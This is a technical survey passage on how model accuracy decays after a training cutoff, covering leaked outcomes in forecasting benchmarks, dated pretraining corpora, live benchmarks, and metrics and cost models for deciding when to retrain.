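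$$s = (c - Y)^2 - (P - Y)^2$$

Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Each squared error is a Brier loss, so a positive s means the model's forecast was more accurate than the crowd's. If the crowd gave an event a 60% chance, the model gave it 80%, and it happened, s is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12.

The comparison of earlier and later questions included only those that resolved at least 30 days after a model's cutoff, so that no outcome could be in its training data. Four of five leading models did significantly better on the earlier questions, by 0.044 to 0.061. This is probably because a model's knowledge helps less the further a question lies from its cutoff, although an auditor would normally take the pattern as a sign that outcomes had leaked into the training data.

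Let g be the time from the cutoff to the date on which a question resolves, so that g is negative before the cutoff. The measured loss is

$$m(g) = m_0(g) - L(g),$$

where $m_0$ is the loss with legitimate knowledge alone and L is the reduction due to leaked information. After the cutoff, L is zero. Before it, the scores reveal only the difference. If the measured Brier loss is 0.15, the honest loss could lie anywhere between 0.15 and the maximum of 1, and the leak could be worth anything from 0 to 0.85. More questions make the 0.15 more precise but don't narrow the range.

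In any plot of a pretrained model's accuracy by year, a fall after the training cutoff can mean that the model's knowledge is out of date, that answers to the newer test questions did not leak into its training data, or both.

Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to bring in outside information. The first looks for a sudden jump in loss at the cutoff date, which suggests a leak because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while leaked outcomes stop at the cutoff. The second uses a control model that cannot have seen the outcomes but whose performance changes over the period as the tested model's would without leakage. Subtracting the control's change from the tested model's change leaves the leak. The estimate depends on the choice of control. No estimate was significantly positive with a well-matched control, but one rose to 0.055 when they used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo instead.

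### How large the leak can be

Zhang and Stadie also created a leak of known size. They continued training two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same 95 million tokens (words or pieces of words), including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, and the other's omitted them, so both copies gained the same recent knowledge but only one could learn the answers.

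The copies performed alike on questions without such documents. One document per question lowered the Brier loss by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. The jump at the cutoff was 0.052, about twice the true average gain of 0.024. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no". The copy trained on them became biased toward "no", which raised its loss on later questions and enlarged the jump.

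A model can benefit from a leak without memorizing the answer. Suppose leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value to the true outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times the honest error, so an honest loss of $b_0$ falls by

$$b_0\left[1-(1-w)^2\right] = b_0\,w(2-w).$$

Moving halfway to the answer gives 75% of the benefit of knowing it. The gain also grows with $b_0$, so a leak helps most on questions the model would otherwise get badly wrong. With 64 documents per question, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth, although the formula predicted a larger gain for the hardest. A leak can therefore hide the surprises that a test on future data should include.

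Evidence from commercial models is mixed. Zhang and Stadie found no significant jump at the cutoffs of four leading models, but their test could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.05 to 0.11. When they compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that related models had made in real time, they found a jump of 0.078 at its cutoff (confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124), although only 60 questions fell on one side of the cutoff. On LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had an advantage of about 9 points on problems from before their own cutoffs, which disappeared on later problems.

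Another way to measure the leak is to train models that can't have it. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve language models from scratch, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of web text, selected by the date a crawler collected each page. A page collected in 2015 may have been written much earlier, but the model with a 2015 cutoff was trained on no pages collected after that year.

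They had the models label 61,290 headlines about companies as good, bad or neutral for the share price, then tested how well the labels predicted the next day's return. In the leak-free version, the model with a cutoff in the year before the headline labeled it. In the leaky version, the 2024 model labeled every headline. A one-standard-deviation improvement in the label went with a return 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percent) higher in the leak-free version and 33.0 higher in the leaky one. By this measure, the leak raised the result by about 17%.

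Yan and colleagues highlight a larger number, a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points. This is the return per standard deviation of the difference between the two labels, in a regression that also includes the leak-free label. It therefore doesn't measure how much the leak inflates the result.

The premium could even be positive without a leak. If two models each misread some headlines, a second set of labels helps, whatever the models' cutoffs. The published figures imply a correlation of only about 0.56 between the two sets of labels. They also imply that the older models' labels improve on those of the 2024 model, although the older models have no future knowledge to add. Repeating the regression with two models that share a cutoff would show how much of the premium comes from having a second set of labels.

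He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, judged the leak to be modest in a similar test of stock returns. Their model ChronoBERT, whose training data stops at a set date, did about as well as state-of-the-art models without that restriction.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) suggests measuring the leak of future information by comparing a model trained only on text from before a cutoff date with an ordinary model of similar size, such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. But the two models also differ in quality. In Yan and colleagues' test, that Llama model scored 29.5 basis points, while the leak-free ChronoGPT-Instruct scored 5.8. A leak is unlikely to explain Llama's lead, because the 2024 version of ChronoGPT-Instruct scored 0.0 even though its training data could have covered the whole test period.

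### How language models age

In the first studies of aging in language models, results varied by task. Lazaridou and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, found that language models are worse at predicting text from after their training period, and that their performance declines further as the text gets newer. Luu and colleagues (2022) compared tasks based on scientific papers, news, reviews and tweets, and found that performance declines much more on some than on others. Agarwal and Nenkova (2022), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, found little deterioration on some tasks.

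These findings are compatible because new names and expressions make text harder for a language model to predict, but a classifier that doesn't depend on those words can remain accurate.

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured how models trained on web text age. They trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of three large web collections and tested it on every year. Each model's excess loss over a model trained on the test year grew smoothly with the gap between training and test years. It grew faster when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the amount of data can't explain the pattern.

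Changes in the collection method can explain part of it. In 2017, Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, began to include more websites. The number of distinct hosts doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. A model trained on earlier pages is therefore tested on a different selection of websites as well as newer text.

### Benchmarks that date the pretraining data

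*TiC-CLIP* (2023) provides dated pretraining data for models like CLIP, which learn to match pictures with text. Its largest dataset has 12.7 billion image–text pairs from 2014 to 2022, each labeled with its collection time. OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on data up to 2020, lost about 8% in the *TiC-CLIP* evaluations. The paper also showed that using existing CLIP models to filter training data can skew it toward older pairs.

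Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) did the same for language models in *TiC-LM*. They divided Common Crawl into 114 releases from May 2013 to July 2024, with 2.9 trillion tokens available for training. They removed duplicates only within each release and left out a standard quality filter because it had been trained on pages from all dates.

A model first trains on 110 billion tokens from May 2013, then on each later release, with the remaining token budget split equally among them. After every update, it predicts held-out pages from all periods. The results form a drift matrix, except that Li and colleagues subtract the score of a reference model trained on all releases to allow for differences in difficulty. They call this difference regret.

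The next table shows average regret, measured in log-perplexity, for models with 3 billion parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token, so lower is better.

| Training | Tokens | Older pages | Pages from the latest release | Future pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Half new, half old data, with a falling learning rate | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
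| Equal amounts from every release so far | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Seven models retrained from scratch | 1.16 trillion in total | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

A regret of 0.145 means a perplexity about 16% higher than the reference model's. Repeating old data almost eliminates forgetting but doesn't help with future pages, where the model trained only on new data does best by a small margin.

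Li and colleagues emphasize that updating one model with a mixture of old and new data works about as well as retraining every two years and takes 2.6 times less computation. In that comparison, the updated model has 440 billion training tokens, while the latest retrained model has only 220 billion. With 220 billion tokens, the updated model does worse than the retrained models on older pages (0.025 against −0.003) and on pages from the latest release (0.055 against 0.037). The advantage of updating is that a team needs only one long training run.

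How much models age also varies by subject, as Luu and colleagues had found. For the model trained only on new data, average regret on future material ranged from 0.013 for answers on a mathematics site to 0.175 for the documentation of PyTorch, a fast-changing software library. Repeating old data helped with mathematics but hurt with PyTorch, because much of the old data predates the library.

TiC-LM measures how models age mainly by how well they predict text. Li and colleagues tried to build versions that measure accuracy, but the results were too noisy for models of this size. A team therefore can't use higher perplexity on future pages to work out how many more questions its model will get wrong.

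### Using dated scores to choose a model

Few teams can pretrain a model for every cutoff, so most have to choose among existing models, and benchmarks usually report one score pooled over many years. Thomas and colleagues tested whether separate scores for each period would help. They ran 19 open models on 12 dated datasets, including medical questions, patents, court decisions and Wild-Time's arXiv titles. The models come from 13 networks, six of which count twice because they were tested both with and without extended reasoning.

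For each model and dataset, they predicted the next period's score from earlier ones. The table gives the average error of these predictions.

| Prediction | Next year, in points | Next month, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all earlier periods | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Score from the latest period | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model | 1.94 | 1.34 |

For yearly scores, using only the latest year removes about a third of the error, and a forecasting model adds little.

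In most of these tests, "next year" is later in the dataset but still earlier than the model's cutoff. The financial questions end in 2019, while the models came out in 2024 and 2025. Scores can therefore change even if the model isn't out of date, because questions get easier or the training data cover some years better. On a news dataset that ends in 2020, GPT-5.6 does better on recent news than on older news, but when it has to match citations to papers, it does worse on recent papers.

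On LiveCodeBench, predicting scores from the latest month's score instead of the historical mean cut the error by 45.1% across 28 models. In a stricter check, Thomas and colleagues restricted both the earlier and the predicted months to those after each model's cutoff, and the error still fell by 39.0%. The benefit of recent scores therefore doesn't depend on leaked problems.

Pooling can also lead a team to choose the wrong model. On Wild-Time's arXiv task, choosing by historical mean would have selected Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for all 11 years that Thomas and colleagues predicted, although Qwen3-32B with reasoning was the best model in ten of them. Earlier years in which Llama led kept dominating the mean. This was their most severe case, and the dataset's unreliable dates make it hard to say when the lead changed.

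Across all datasets, yearly predictions that took time into account roughly halved the number of times the chosen model was more than two points worse than the best one. With monthly scores, using only the latest month led to worse model choices than using the historical mean, even though it gave a smaller prediction error. If next month's questions are harder for every model, all the predictions are too high by a similar amount, and correcting that error doesn't change the ranking. Without this shared error, the latest month's advantage in prediction error shrinks from 19.8% to 3.3%.

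### Live benchmarks

The safest way to keep answers out of the training data is to collect predictions before the answers exist. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that forecast time series. The benchmark follows the 400 most-starred repositories on GitHub and counts new issues, code contributions and stars. At each cutoff, a model receives the past counts and forecasts the next hours, days, weeks or month. The benchmark scores the forecasts once the real counts arrive.

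In the results up to February 12, 2026, the four pretrained models outperformed all the classical methods, and Google's TimesFM did best on three of four summary measures. The ranking depends on the measure. Repeating the value from the previous season gives fairly good single-value forecasts, with an average rank of 5.4 among eleven methods, but poor estimates of uncertainty, with a rank of 9.5.

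Garza and colleagues point out that these rankings are provisional. The daily forecasts started on January 4 and move forward a week at a time, so the results include at most six starting dates. The earliest monthly cutoff, October 1, 2025, also precedes the release of Chronos-2, one of the models tested, so the Chronos-2 forecast for that month can't have been live. The protocol is also unclear, because the horizon for the weekly forecasts is four weeks in the text but one week in the table of settings.

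Live tests also take as long as the aging they measure, so a team may have replaced a model before learning how it performs three years after its cutoff. Dated pretraining gives an answer immediately, but so far mostly for small models.

Another drawback is that the difficulty changes with every new batch of data. Garza and colleagues therefore divide each model's error by the error of a method that always predicts zero, while Zhang and Stadie subtract the crowd's loss. These baselines' errors can change too. If activity in a software project nearly stops, predicting zero becomes almost perfect and the ratio becomes unstable, so Garza and colleagues set a minimum for the denominator. If the crowd improves, a model's lead shrinks even if its own forecasts are no worse.

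Raw scores from different dates are not comparable, because the questions may differ in difficulty. Suppose model A gets 60% on questions from the spring and model B gets 66% on questions from the autumn. If an unchanged reference model scores 50% in the spring and 57% in the autumn, the autumn questions were probably easier. Model A is 10 points ahead of the reference and model B only 9, so B's higher score is not evidence that it is better. The reference model's training data is also more out of date by the autumn, so its seven-point rise may understate how much easier the questions became. The most reliable comparison is to run A and B on the same new questions, but this requires an unchanged copy of A, and companies often withdraw old models.

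Even with new questions, the evaluator has to know when a model's training ended. Companies give approximate cutoffs, later rounds of training can add newer information, and a model with a search tool can look up the answer. It helps to leave a margin after the stated cutoff, such as the 30 days Zhang and Stadie used. Test material can also have misleading dates, as it does on arXiv, so the evaluator should check that the answer itself did not exist before the cutoff.

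## Deciding when to retrain

A drift matrix shows how a model's accuracy changes with age, but not when a team should replace the model. The Stability Horizon and the Drift Horizon of Iovine and colleagues address this question, but neither includes the cost of retraining, which can change the decision.

### The Stability Horizon and the Drift Horizon

The Stability Horizon is based on the Temporal Transfer Ratio g, the model's accuracy divided by that of an oracle trained on the test period. It is the largest number of periods h after which a model trained at time t still keeps at least a fraction δ of the oracle's accuracy:

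$$SH_\delta(t) = \max\{h \geq 0 : g(t,t+h) \geq \delta\}$$

The Drift Horizon needs no oracle. In each period, the evaluator takes the absolute difference between the model's current accuracy and its accuracy at the time of training, subtracts a tolerance ε, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero:

$$S_h = \max\big(0,\; S_{h-1} + |A(t,t+h)-A(t,t)| - \epsilon\big), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

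The horizon is the first period in which the total exceeds a threshold λ. For the year-1 model of the invented matrix, which starts at 90%, a tolerance of 2 points gives these values:

| Years since training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86 | 80 | 70 | 74 |
| Share of oracle accuracy | 94.5% | 90.9% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Difference from 90% | 4 | 10 | 20 | 16 |
| Running total | 2 | 10 | 28 | 42 |

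With δ = 0.9, the Stability Horizon is two years. With a threshold of 15 points, the Drift Horizon is three years.

Iovine and colleagues report an average Stability Horizon of 5.1 years for fine-tuning and an average Drift Horizon of 6.4 years on the satellite images of FMoW-Time. These figures overstate how durable the models are.

The reported Stability Horizons use δ = 0.6. The fine-tuning oracles average about 36% accuracy, so a model with 22% accuracy would still count as stable. Fine-tuned models keep 76% of the oracles' accuracy on average, so most horizons would probably be much shorter with δ = 0.9, the example value in the definition.

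The Drift Horizon average depends on an arbitrary value assigned to models that never cross the threshold. The evaluation window is six years long, and these models are counted as 7 years. Eight of the ten models never crossed, and the other two crossed after two and six years. Counting the eight as 10 years would raise the average from 6.4 to 8.8 without any new evidence. Reporting that two of ten models crossed the threshold within six years is more informative. The Stability Horizon has a similar problem, because four of its ten values are at the six-year limit.

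Iovine and colleagues' six methods have similar Drift Horizons, between 6.0 and 6.7 years. The cap at 7 is a more likely explanation than the common limit to adaptation that the researchers infer. A-GEM scores only 6.9% on future images, yet its Drift Horizon of 6.3 years is longer than the 6.0 years for Synaptic Intelligence, which scores 26.8%.

The paper sets the threshold λ to 15 points but doesn't list a value for the tolerance ε, which must have been large. The MoCo pipeline loses an average of 11.5 points on future images. Without a tolerance, its cumulative loss would pass 15 points in the second year, but its average horizon is 6.1 years. To stay below the threshold for six years, a model with that loss would need a tolerance of at least 11.5 − 15/6, or 9 points a year.

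The definitions also need some changes. The Drift Horizon uses the absolute difference, so a model that improves also counts as drifting. A model whose accuracy stays 5 points above its starting level crosses the 15-point threshold in the sixth year. This can happen in practice, since the networks that Holzinger and Colletti trained on portraits through 1978 did better on later years. A series of harder years can also push a model past the threshold even if retraining would not help. Replacing the absolute difference with the oracle's accuracy minus the model's would solve both problems. For the year-1 model, the running total would then be 3, 9 and 21 points, so the horizon would still be three years.

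The Stability Horizon can hide an early failure because its formula takes the last period above the threshold δ. If a model keeps 95%, 70% and 92% of the oracle's accuracy in three successive years, its horizon at δ = 0.9 is three years, although it fell below the threshold in the second. Ending the horizon at the first failure would give one year. Iovine and colleagues seem to intend this, since they write in a figure caption that crossing below δ ends the horizon.

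### Adding the cost of retraining

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, weigh the cost of errors against the cost of retraining. Suppose a model makes N predictions per period, each error costs e, and each retraining costs c. If $E_{r(t),t}$ is the error rate in period t of the most recently trained model, and R is the number of retrainings, the total cost over T periods is

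$$C = eN\left(\alpha R + \sum_{t=1}^{T} E_{r(t),t}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{eN}.$$

The ratio α is the cost of one retraining, expressed as an error rate. If a system makes 100,000 predictions a year and retraining it once costs as much as 10,000 errors, α is 0.1, so one retraining costs as much as an error rate 10 percentage points higher for a year.

In the invented matrix, a team could start with the year-1 model and use it in year 2. It could then retrain at the end of years 2, 3 and 4, with each new model going into use the following year. Adding up the yearly error rates gives the best schedule for each number of retrainings:

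| Retrainings | Best timing | Sum of yearly error rates, in points | Cheapest if one retraining costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90 | More than 21 points |
| 1 | After year 2 or year 3 | 69 | 7 to 21 points |
| 2 | After years 2 and 3 | 62 | 2 to 7 points |
| 3 | Every year | 60 | Less than 2 points |

Based on a Stability Horizon of two years, a team would replace the first model after year 3. That is one of the best choices if each retraining carries a penalty of 10 points. But the team should retrain twice if the penalty is 5 points, and keep the old model if it is 25, even though accuracy falls to 70% in year 4.

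Regol and colleagues' formula overstates the benefit of retraining here, because it allows a model trained on data from a period to serve that same period. Under this assumption, retraining every year would reduce the summed error rates from 90 points to 48, rather than to 60. The difference matters less if the periods are short. *When to Retrain* (2026), a study of retraining under budget and time limits, likewise points out that the old model keeps making predictions until the new one is ready, a delay that it says theoretical work on retraining costs typically ignores.

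Regol and colleagues also derive a limit on the number of worthwhile retrainings. If L is the largest difference in error between two consecutive models on the same data, and α is the cost of retraining, the best schedule has at most $T - \sqrt{\alpha/L}$ retrainings. In the invented matrix, L is 8 points and T is 4, so the formula rules out retraining only if α is more than 72 points. But under their own timing, retraining already stops being worthwhile at 29 points.

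### Deciding without knowing the future

The schedules in the table use error rates that a team would not know in advance. Regol and colleagues' method, UPF, forecasts them. It fits a simple regression to the errors of a few earlier models, using the training period, the test period, the gap between them and measures of how much the data changed. It then compares the predicted total cost of retraining now with that of waiting, using the 95th percentile of each to allow for uncertainty.

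On records of Australian electricity prices, the results were:

| Policy | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Accuracy | Total cost | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best schedule in hindsight | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 | 0.0 | 66% | 2.68 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 | 0.1 | 68% | 2.69 |
| ADWIN, a drift detector | 1.0 | 70% | 2.47 | 1.0 | 70% | 3.27 |

ADWIN triggers retraining when it detects a statistical change in the data, regardless of cost. It therefore retrains too rarely when retraining is cheap and too often when it is expensive.

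Averaged over a range of retraining costs, UPF has the lowest total cost of the practical methods on six of seven datasets, all but one of flight delays. The comparison omits the simple policy of retraining every period. The totals imply about eight periods, so at a cost of α = 0.1 per retraining, that policy would cost 0.8 for retraining. If it matched the best schedule's 83% accuracy, errors would add 1.36, for a total of 2.16, compared with 2.24 for UPF.

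*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) introduces CARA, the method that performed best on flight delays. CARA is designed to account for which predictions users ask for. If a real estate firm mostly appraises mansions, a change in the price of studio apartments is a poor reason to retrain. CARA therefore gives more weight to errors on new data similar to the current requests. The staleness cost is this weighted error minus the same model's weighted error on its training data. One version of CARA retrains when the staleness cost exceeds a threshold tuned on past data.

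Regol and colleagues object that the staleness cost assumes the data's difficulty stays constant. Harder data can raise this cost even if retraining won't help, just as it can widen the gap between ID and OOD performance.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's averages on real data contradict their claim that their method achieves better accuracy than drift detectors with fewer retrainings. Each cell gives the accuracy, with the number of retrainings in parentheses.

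| Dataset | Never retrain | CARA, threshold version | ADWIN | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 64% (0) | 68% (2.4) | 72% (20.0) | 73% (11.6) |
| Flight delays | 54% (0) | 60% (27.7) | 62% (24.0) | 60% (10.6) |
| Forest cover | 53% (0) | 66% (16.6) | 80% (43.2) | 76% (26.0) |

DDM, a detector that monitors the model's error rate, matches CARA's accuracy on flight delays with fewer than half the retrainings. CARA's figures are averages over many retraining costs, and Mahadevan and Mathioudakis report that it is more accurate than the detectors when those costs are low. CARA's main advantage is that it retrains less when costs rise.

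### Fixed schedules and triggers

Many teams retrain on a fixed schedule. Böther, Robroek and colleagues (2023) used *Modyn*, a software platform for repeated training, to compare fixed schedules with automatic triggers on Yearbook. At each update, they continued training the same network on the portraits collected since the previous update. For each three-year test window, they scored the latest model available at that point.

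| When the network trains | Trainings | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 75 | 93.1% |
| Every 3 years | 26 | 92.8% |
| Every 5 years | About 15 | 92.4% |
| Automatic drift threshold | 14 | 92.7% |
| Fixed drift threshold, 1-day window | 8 | 90.1% |
| Fixed drift threshold, 5-day window | 3 | 88% |

The number of trainings for the five-year schedule is an estimate based on the length of the series. Training 75 times instead of 26 adds only 0.3 points of accuracy. Both schedules use the same total amount of training data, so training less often mainly saves rounds of testing and deployment. It would also save a lot of computation for a team that retrains from scratch on all its data.

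The drift triggers compare the network's features for new and earlier portraits, so they don't require labels. The automatic version starts training when the latest drift score is in the top 5% of the previous 15 scores, which in practice means it has to be about the highest. Even without drift, a new score would be the highest of 16 about once in 16 checks, so some of the 14 trainings may be false alarms.

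This trigger is most fairly compared with the five-year schedule, which has about the same number of trainings and is 0.3 points less accurate. The held-out set has fewer than 4,000 portraits, so each average has a standard error of around 0.4 points. The error of the difference may be smaller because both policies are tested on the same portraits, but 0.3 points is still weak evidence that timing the updates helped. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026), which treats retraining as a series of decisions with delayed feedback, includes a fixed schedule with a matched number of updates to make the same kind of comparison.

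Triggers based on accuracy need recent labels, and their thresholds can be hard to set. On a version of the arXiv data with precise dates, Böther and colleagues' network trained 12 times with a 70% accuracy threshold and 154 times with a 75% threshold. If even a new model can't reach the threshold, the system will keep retraining.

A retraining trigger that doesn't use labels can miss a change in the relation between inputs and labels. In *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026), a trigger based on the entropy of the changing data performed nearly as well as daily retraining on synthetic, financial and web-traffic data, with far fewer updates. It did much worse than daily retraining on heart recordings, because the relation between inputs and labels changed without producing a strong enough entropy signal.

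### How much history to use

A team that retrains also has to choose which data to keep. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) introduced EMDOT, a framework that simulates deploying a model at each point in a medical dataset and tests it on all later periods. They measured AUC on six data sources, including cancer registries, COVID-19 records and chest X-rays.

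They compared training on all past data with training on only the last four periods. To separate the effect of the data's age from that of its quantity, they also trained on a random sample of the full history, equal in size to the recent window. As the models aged, those trained on the full history were more reliable on every source except the national COVID-19 data. For liver transplants, hospital records and X-rays, this advantage seems to come from having more data, because the random sample did no better than the recent window.

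Training on old records can also help when variables disappear from the data. In the lung cancer data, a set of variables describing the extent of the disease appeared in 1988 and disappeared in 2003. Models trained only on years with these variables got much worse when the variables disappeared. Models that were also trained on data from before 1988 avoided the drop, probably because they had learned to predict without these variables.

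On the national COVID-19 data, the recent window was better at every model age. The pandemic was changing quickly, and a few months provided enough examples because the dataset has 941,140 patients and few variables.

The best type of model also depends on how often a team retrains. For lung cancer, a neural network was better than logistic regression at first, but worse once the models were about four years old. A hospital that retrains every year should choose the network, while one that expects to keep a model for a decade may be better off with logistic regression.

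### Does benchmark decay predict decay in use?

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four types of regression model on 32 datasets and found degradation in 91% of the 128 model-dataset combinations. They trained models on a year of data at random dates, tested them after random delays, and divided the later squared error by the error at training time.

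The 91% is not a general estimate of how often models decay. Vela and colleagues don't say how large an increase in error counts as degradation. Their datasets cover only 15 airports, 11 stocks, four outpatient clinics and the weather in one city, so most of the evidence comes from flights and share prices. The random forests also can't predict a share price higher than any in their training data, so a rising price is enough to make their predictions worse.

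Two models can degrade differently on the same data. In one example, a neural network became inaccurate after about a year, while a linear model remained accurate. Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift alone can't show when to retrain, and recommend measuring the deployed model's error as often as possible.

Differences between benchmarks are another reason for caution, because two studies of the same database could lead a hospital to opposite conclusions about how soon to retrain. On MIMIC-IV, Wild-Time's mortality models lost 18 points of AUC, while Zhou and colleagues found fairly stable performance when predicting deaths in intensive care. The studies differ in their patients, outcomes and training periods. Wild-Time also uses diagnosis codes as inputs, and the coding system changed during its test period.

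All of these studies replay historical data. Some evidence comes from systems in use, but it concerns the value of retraining. Böther and colleagues cite the food delivery company GrubHub, whose purchase rate was 20% higher with daily retraining than with weekly. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) found that retraining in response to drift reduced the energy use of models that predict failures. For forecasts of computing capacity, *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) compares the existing practice of monthly retraining with retraining when a detector signals a change.

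None of these studies checks whether the decay measured on a benchmark predicted the same model's decay after deployment. Regol and colleagues come closest, because UPF's lower costs suggest that past decay contains some information about future decay, but their test also used historical records.

A team can collect the missing evidence by keeping a frozen copy of each model it replaces. Whenever new labels arrive, it can score the old copies and the current model, then compare the results with the decay it predicted. Each round adds a column to the team's own drift matrix, measured on the cases its system handles.
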